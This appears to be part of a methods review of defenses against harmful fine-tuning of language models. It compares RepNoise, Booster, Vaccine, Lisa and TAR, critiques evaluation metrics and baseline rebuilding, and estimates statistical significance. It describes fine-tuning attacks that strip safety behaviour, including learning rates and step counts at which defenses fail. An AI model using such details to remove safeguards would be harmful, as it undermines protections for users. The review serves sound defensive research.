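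| Test compared with StrongREJECT | Rank correlation | Approximate chance of ranking two results in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 | 76% |
| SafetyGap | 0.66 | 74% |
| Policy-Eval | 0.54 | 69% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the changes follow a normal distribution. Two unrelated tests would agree about half the time.

Hossain and colleagues cite these correlations to justify reporting only StrongREJECT in their main experiments. This is reasonable for distinguishing attacks that do a lot of damage from attacks that do little, but less so for close comparisons between defenses. Roughly three in ten comparisons would reverse under Policy-Eval, and these reversals are likely to be most common when two results are nearly equal.

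The tests differ in both their prompts and their scoring methods, so the correlations cannot show which causes the disagreement. The tests also leave out the BeaverTails moderation model and keyword searches, so a reader can't use them to estimate how closely *Booster*'s harmful scores would match StrongREJECT.

### What task accuracy can detect

The next table gives the lowest and highest results among the five methods that Huang and colleagues compared on each task in *Booster*. The last column shows GPT-4's helpfulness rating for AlpacaEval and accuracy for the other tasks. (The GSM8K results probably come from the attack with 5% harmful data.)

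| Customer's task | Test items for accuracy | Harmful score | Accuracy or helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 8.3 to 33.7 | 92.3 to 93.7 |
| AG News | 1,000 | 7.1 to 30.7 | 83.2 to 87.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,000 | 3.7 to 16.6 | 12.0 to 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 122 | 14.3 to 43.4 | 41.4 to 45.7 |

On SST-2, the highest harmful score is about four times the lowest, but the best and worst accuracies differ by only 12 of the 872 test sentences. In the harmful-ratio table, every method's accuracy is between 91.7% and 93.7% whenever the upload contains harmful data. Labeling a review as positive or negative is so easy after 900 training examples that a defense could damage the model considerably without affecting its accuracy on this task.

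GSM8K is harder, but all five methods do badly on it with Llama-2-7B. Booster gets 17.1% of the problems right and the undefended model 15.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Lisa gets 12.0%, which may reflect a real loss of accuracy. But when even the best method fails on 83% of the problems, accuracy has little room to fall, so it is hard to detect whether a defense has made the model worse.

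Fine-tune accuracy can still reveal that a defense stops the model from learning, as it did with EWC. It is best treated as a minimum requirement, because passing shows only that the model can still learn that particular task.

### When general ability matters

Neither SST-2 nor GSM8K shows whether a model has kept its other abilities. A model can lose much of its ability while its harmfulness score rises. This happened to Qwen3-8B when Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings without limiting how much ability the model could lose. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, which is not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, since most of the questions have ten options.

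StrongREJECT can miss damage that makes a model's answers wrong, because it measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct. Fluent instructions with the wrong quantities or steps could receive a high score.

Answers in the wrong format could account for part of such a drop, as happened with TAR. But when Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the MMLU-Pro answers, its grades matched those of their automatic grader 98.4% of the time. Changing the grader did not meaningfully affect their results except for TAR, so format is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

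Their usual 10% limit on lost ability excludes models as damaged as this one, but they could have chosen a different figure. When they relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. A limit also makes more sense for some harms than for others. An attacker who wants help with a dangerous experiment needs a competent model, but a badly damaged one might still write threats or insults.

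Changes in StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of −0.39, so attacks that increased harmfulness more tended to reduce general ability more, but not reliably enough to predict one from the other. MMLU-Pro better predicts changes in other general abilities. In the 28 cases where it fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one coding test each fell by at least 10% between 79% and 89% of the time. Changes in MMLU-Pro did not track changes in LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so a developer worried about biological misuse would need to test those skills separately.

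#### The service provider's reply

For a customer who wants to sort film reviews, accuracy on reviews is a better measure of a fine-tuned model's usefulness than MMLU-Pro, because the customer has little reason to care whether the model can still answer chemistry questions.

The reply is weaker for a defense applied during alignment, because every customer then starts from the altered model. One customer may want a review classifier, and another a general assistant that writes in the company's style. The assistant depends much more than the classifier on abilities that the customer's examples don't teach. A provider should therefore still measure task accuracy, but on a range of tasks that includes open-ended ones and some on which an undefended model does well but not almost perfectly. *Booster* covers four tasks, which is better than relying on SST-2, but its test of open-ended answers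 has only 122 items.

### Matching the measures to the claim

The share of harmful answers and accuracy on customers' tasks are suitable measures for a claim about a fine-tuning service. Even a clumsy harmful answer can cause trouble for the provider, so every one is worth counting. A moderation classifier is good enough to detect large differences between defenses if researchers also check a sample of the flagged answers for nonsense. When the differences are small, they should score the same answers with a second method.

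To support a claim that released weights will stay safe, researchers should pair StrongREJECT, or a similar rating of how useful harmful answers are, with a broad test of ability. They need to run the ability test before the attack to measure how much the defense degrades the model for ordinary users, and again afterward to check whether the attacker still has a working model. If the defense is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, as TAR is, they should replace the harmfulness rating with a test of that knowledge.

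Refusal keywords can support only claims about refusals. For example, they could help check whether a defended model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. TamperBench includes a set of such requests, XSTest, which a provider could run on the aligned model before accepting any customer data.

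## Rebuilt baselines and the ranking of defenses

Good metrics are not enough to show which defense is best, because the team behind a new defense usually reruns the older ones itself, often on a different model and with its own code. If an older defense then performs poorly, it may be weak, or the team may have set it up badly. It can be hard to tell which, as with RepNoise.

### RepNoise in two papers

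In the main attacks in Rosati and colleagues' own paper, the harmfulness score of the model defended with RepNoise never rose above 0.13, while the undefended model's reached at least 0.47. Huang and colleagues then used RepNoise as a baseline in seven sets of experiments in *Booster*. The table gives the average harmful score in each set.

| Experiments | SFT baseline | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
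|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratios, SST-2 | 33.58 | 31.02 | 28.20 | 10.94 |
| Upload sizes, SST-2 | 52.10 | 49.06 | 45.38 | 23.34 |
| Four customer tasks | 29.98 | 28.13 | 25.15 | 14.63 |
| Three models, SST-2 | 41.17 | 43.20 | 30.03 | 7.03 |
| Harmful ratios, GSM8K | 27.60 | 26.60 | 14.50 | 11.48 |
| Upload sizes, GSM8K | 33.50 | 29.98 | 18.05 | 17.43 |
| Three models, GSM8K | 29.17 | 25.13 | 12.90 | 5.57 |

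RepNoise's results are close to those with no defense in every row, and worse in one. Vaccine beats RepNoise in all seven rows, though these are not independent tests because some rows share runs. The RepNoise paper reports the reverse order, with Vaccine scoring 0.70 or more after five of the six attacks. Huang's group developed Vaccine, so each group found that its own defense was better.

The rebuilt RepNoise produced a safe model at first. On Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% of its answers were harmful before any customer fine-tuning, compared with 1.5% for the SFT baseline. The problem appeared only under attack. Huang and colleagues tracked harmful loss during the attack only for SFT and Booster, so their paper can't show whether RepNoise had changed the model as its developers intended.

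### What changed between the papers

| | RepNoise paper | *Booster* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B, base version |
| Defense training | One pass over 10,000 pairs, learning rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 20 passes over 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful answers, with LoRA, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Attack | One pass over 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples | 20 passes over 100 harmful examples and 900 reviews |
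| Attack learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Score | Average probability of harm | Share of answers marked harmful |

A stronger attack is an unlikely explanation, because the attack in *Booster* used a lower learning rate than the smaller attack in the RepNoise paper and at most twice as many harmful examples, counting repeats. When Rosati and colleagues tried a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, even the undefended chat model scored only 0.03. Repetition could still matter, since at the highest learning rate in their main experiments, a second pass over the 10,000 harmful examples was enough to defeat RepNoise.

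The starting model is a more promising explanation. Rosati and colleagues also applied RepNoise to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no earlier safety training. They report that RepNoise removed unsafe behavior, but that the improvement held up less well under attack than it did on chat models. Huang and colleagues tested RepNoise in a similar setting.

RepNoise also depends heavily on how the defender trains it. Rosati and colleagues changed one training setting at a time and repeated an attack that used 10,000 examples and a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. The undefended model scored 0.73 after this attack. Here $\beta$ is the weight of one term in RepNoise's loss.

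| Defense training | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 0.12 |
| Learning rate $4 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.74 |
| Two passes instead of one | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| $\beta = 0.0001$ instead of 0.001 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |

(The paper's text describes seed 17 as one of the better ones, so either the text or the table may be wrong.)

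Huang and colleagues trained for 20 passes, although two had been enough to ruin the defense in the original setting. The learning rates are harder to compare because LoRA usually needs a higher one. Using LoRA may also have weakened the defense. RepNoise works by changing the model throughout its layers, and it gave no protection when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during defense training. LoRA can change every layer, but only in limited ways.

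The rebuilt version of RepNoise may also have lacked the paired data the method needs. RepNoise uses a safe and a harmful answer to the same question, so that it can leave the question alone and act only on the answers. Rosati and colleagues found the defense much more fragile without such pairs. *Booster* describes the safe and harmful sets as separate samples of 5,000, which would break the pairs unless the team made an exception for RepNoise.

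The RepNoise paper is also inconsistent about its weights. Its main formula multiplies the noise term by $\alpha$ and the harmful-loss term by $\beta$, but its pseudocode does the reverse. Huang and colleagues list $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the values that Rosati and colleagues chose. With these values, following the wrong version would change the ratio of the two terms' weights by a factor of a million. The published code should show which version is right, but the *Booster* paper doesn't say which one Huang and colleagues followed.

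Even the correct weights might not suit a new model. Rosati and colleagues ran a new search for Qwen 1.5 chat models and chose $\beta = 0.25$. *Booster* lists no separate value for Qwen2-7B, on which RepNoise did worse than the baseline on SST-2. The successful results on Qwen 1.5 also call for some caution, because Rosati and colleagues say that very low scores often came from models that had broken down and wrote nonsense.

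The papers provide evidence for several of these explanations, but they can't show how much each contributed, because neither team ran the same implementation in both settings. A direct test would be to run the *Booster* team's version of RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the original data and settings. If it matched the original result, the team could then change the starting model, the training method and the data one at a time.

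### Testing the released model

Researchers can avoid rebuilding a defense if its developers release the defended weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tests the released RepNoise and TAR models by fine-tuning them on harmful BeaverTails examples in batches of six. It reports the average number of training steps before more than 60% of a model's answers were harmful.

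| Learning rate | Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 293 | Not reached in 2,597 | Not reached in 2,597 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 96 | 216 | 103 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 76 | 143 | 76 |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 63 | 130 | 76 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 40 | 63 | 46 |

RepNoise lasted about 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the undefended model at every rate except the lowest. These ratios are approximate because RepNoise's developers had built it on an older Llama. Still, RepNoise failed within 216 steps at four of the five rates. Domenic Rosati is the first author of both this paper and the RepNoise paper, so a rival's poor implementation cannot explain the result. *Booster* may have treated RepNoise unfairly, but its low estimate of RepNoise's durability was roughly correct.

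The same paper also tests how quickly fine-tuning restores knowledge of dangerous biology, using a RepNoise model that other researchers had trained. TAR lasted 66 steps and RepNoise lasted 30 at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$. The ranking of the two defenses thus depended on what the attacker wanted to recover, even without any rebuilding by the testers.

### How much tuning can change a result

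Booster is also sensitive to its own settings. The tables below show the harmful score after the default SST-2 attack as Huang and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the penalty weight, and $\alpha$, the size of the simulated attack step.

| $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 5 (default) | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 25.6 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 77.2 |

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 (default) | 0.5 | 1 |
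|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 31.8 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 72.4 | 78.0 |

In a paper that used Booster as a baseline with $\alpha = 0.5$, Booster would appear to more than double the harm. Task accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it was still 92.7% at that setting and 93.6% at $\lambda = 100$.

Tuning a new defense while leaving an old one at its default settings therefore biases the comparison. Let $S_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)$ be the old defense's harmful score at its default settings, and let a star mark the best score each defense can reach. The gap in the published table is

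$$S_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)-S^*_{\text{new}}=\big[S^*_{\text{old}}-S^*_{\text{new}}\big]+\big[S_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)-S^*_{\text{old}}\big]$$

The first bracket is the real difference between the defenses. The second bracket is the harm that tuning the old defense would have removed, and it can't be negative. It could be small if the default settings suit the new experiment, but for a defense as sensitive to its settings as RepNoise, it could account for the whole gap.

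Chance adds to the bias. If five settings are equally good and their measured scores vary only randomly, the lowest of the five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too low.

#### Who tuned what

The appendix to *Booster* reports a search over five values of Vaccine's main setting and four values of Lisa's, but mentions no search for RepNoise. The team did not simply pick Booster's best results, since Booster's default settings scored 8.3 and other settings did better, at 5.2 and 4.7. The team also used one set of values for all four customer tasks, although it found that the best values differed between tasks.

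The time required may explain the missing search. Aligning a model took 2.69 hours with RepNoise and 1.06 with Vaccine. Lisa can reuse a single aligned model, so testing four values of its setting takes about an hour in total. Rosati and colleagues list 30 combinations of RepNoise's two weights, and trying them all would have taken more than 80 hours.

The comparison in the RepNoise paper is at least as uneven. For their own defense, Rosati and colleagues searched over values of the two weights, seven learning rates and three training lengths, up to 630 combinations in all. For Vaccine, they report only two values of its setting, 1 and 10, not the 5 that Huang and colleagues later chose. They also tested Security Vectors, which adds a temporary set of parameters during fine-tuning so that the model has less to learn from harmful data, but they left out part of its training procedure because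 the original paper didn't describe it in enough detail.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

Some published gaps are too small to need an explanation. If a model's true score is $s$, written as a proportion, and the test has $m$ items, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m}}$$

For a harmful score of 33.7% on 1,000 prompts, this is 1.5 points. It is 0.9 points for an accuracy of 93% on the 872 SST-2 sentences, and about 4.5 points for a helpfulness score of 45% on AlpacaEval's 122 requests. (The published AlpacaEval scores all match whole or half points out of 104, so the usable test may have been even smaller.)

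The gap between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score, because both scores are uncertain. The next table treats the two scores as independent, but all the models answered the same prompts, so the gap's true standard error may be somewhat smaller.

| Comparison in *Booster* | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and Booster, harmful score on SST-2 | 25.4 | 1.7 |
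| SFT and RepNoise, harmful score on SST-2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT and RepNoise, harmful score on SST-2 with Qwen2-7B | 8.4, with RepNoise worse | 2.0 |
| SFT and Booster, harmful score on AlpacaEval | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Lisa and Booster, harmful score on GSM8K | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Highest and lowest accuracy on SST-2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Highest and lowest helpfulness on AlpacaEval | 4.3 | about 6 |

A gap of more than two standard errors is unlikely to come from the choice of test items alone. Booster's lead on SST-2 easily exceeds that threshold, but its lead over the undefended model on AlpacaEval does not. The differences in accuracy and helpfulness don't exceed it either, so these results are not enough to rank the defenses by how well the customer's model works.

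RepNoise's small lead over SFT at the default setting could also be due to chance. With 20% harmful data, the gap grows to 6.2 points, or nearly three standard errors, so the rebuilt version may have given a little protection against stronger attacks.

These calculations cover only the choice of test items. Training the same model again can also change its score, and *Booster* happens to report two pairs of scores that give some indication of how much. Booster with $\alpha = 0$ is equivalent to the SFT baseline, but the paper reports scores of 31.8 and 33.7 for the two. That gap could easily be sampling error. The paper's two scores for Booster at its default settings, 8.3 and 4.0, are about four standard errors apart. This larger gap probably reflects variation between training runs, unless the settings differed in some way the paper doesn't mention.

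If other defenses vary as much between runs, two of them would have to differ by about nine points to pass the same test. This is a rough guide, since it rests on one pair of runs. By this standard, Booster's leads on SST-2 and AG News are still convincing, but the order of Lisa, Vaccine and RepNoise on SST-2 is not, because their scores at the default setting span only 8.4 points. RepNoise may need an even wider margin, given how much its results changed with the random seed.

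### A test by another team

Hossain and colleagues had no defense of their own in the *SafeTuneBed* comparison, so they had less reason to favor one. They tested ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and three defenses, Lisa, Vaccine and Safe LoRA, on seven customer tasks. The tasks were SST-2, AG News, GSM8K, summarizing dialogues, writing database queries, and following the general instructions in Alpaca and Dolly. All runs started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 0%, 5% or 30% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

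With 30% harmful data, Lisa gave the best protection. On Alpaca, for example, 18.6% of its answers to harmful prompts contained no refusal phrase, compared with 38.5% for both Vaccine and undefended LoRA. GPT-4o-mini rated Lisa 2.01, Vaccine 3.28 and LoRA 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5. Vaccine helped somewhat with 5% harmful data but lost most of its advantage at 30%.

With no harmful data, Lisa did worst. Its attack success rate reached 39% on one task, while the rates for Vaccine and LoRA ranged from 12% to 25%. GPT-4o-mini also gave Lisa the highest harmfulness rating, 3.04, so the result isn't just a flaw of the keyword search. Hossain and colleagues list Safe LoRA among the defenses they tested but report no results for it in their written discussion.

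*Booster* also reports that Lisa outperforms Vaccine under heavy attack. The two teams used different starting models, test prompts and scoring methods, so their agreement is good evidence for this part of the ranking. Their results differ on harmless data, where Lisa had the lowest harmful score in *Booster*.

An independent comparison can still be poorly tuned. Vaccine's main setting was 0.1 in *SafeTuneBed* and 5 in *Booster*, while Lisa's was 1 in *SafeTuneBed* and 0.01 in *Booster*. *Booster* tried both *SafeTuneBed* values in its search and rejected them. The best values may well differ for a chat model, but *SafeTuneBed* reports no search that would show this.

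### Why teams keep rebuilding baselines

As of February 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reported finding public defended models for only two published defenses against harmful fine-tuning of open weights, RepNoise and TAR. It names three newer methods with claimed improvements but no released models. The count depends on which defenses are included, since the TamperBench team tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that developers had released.

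Code is easier to find, and it is public for Booster, RepNoise and SafeTuneBed. Huang and colleagues also link to the data they used and write that their code follows the published algorithm without extra tricks. Published code lets other researchers check a suspicious baseline, which they couldn't do from a results table alone.

Released weights also can't entirely replace rebuilding. The public RepNoise model started from a chat model, so comparing it directly with Booster on a base model would mix the effects of the defense and the starting point. Running every defense in one codebase, on one model and against one attack, is the right way to avoid that problem, but it takes a lot of compute. The *SafeTuneBed* experiments took about 200 hours on a high-end graphics card, even without a search for each defense's best settings.

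A precaution that takes less compute would be to rerun each older defense once in its original setting, to check that the new code reproduces the published result. The team could then give every defense the same number of tuning trials in the new setting and report that number. Ten trials of RepNoise in the *Booster* setup would take about 28 hours, including the attacks.
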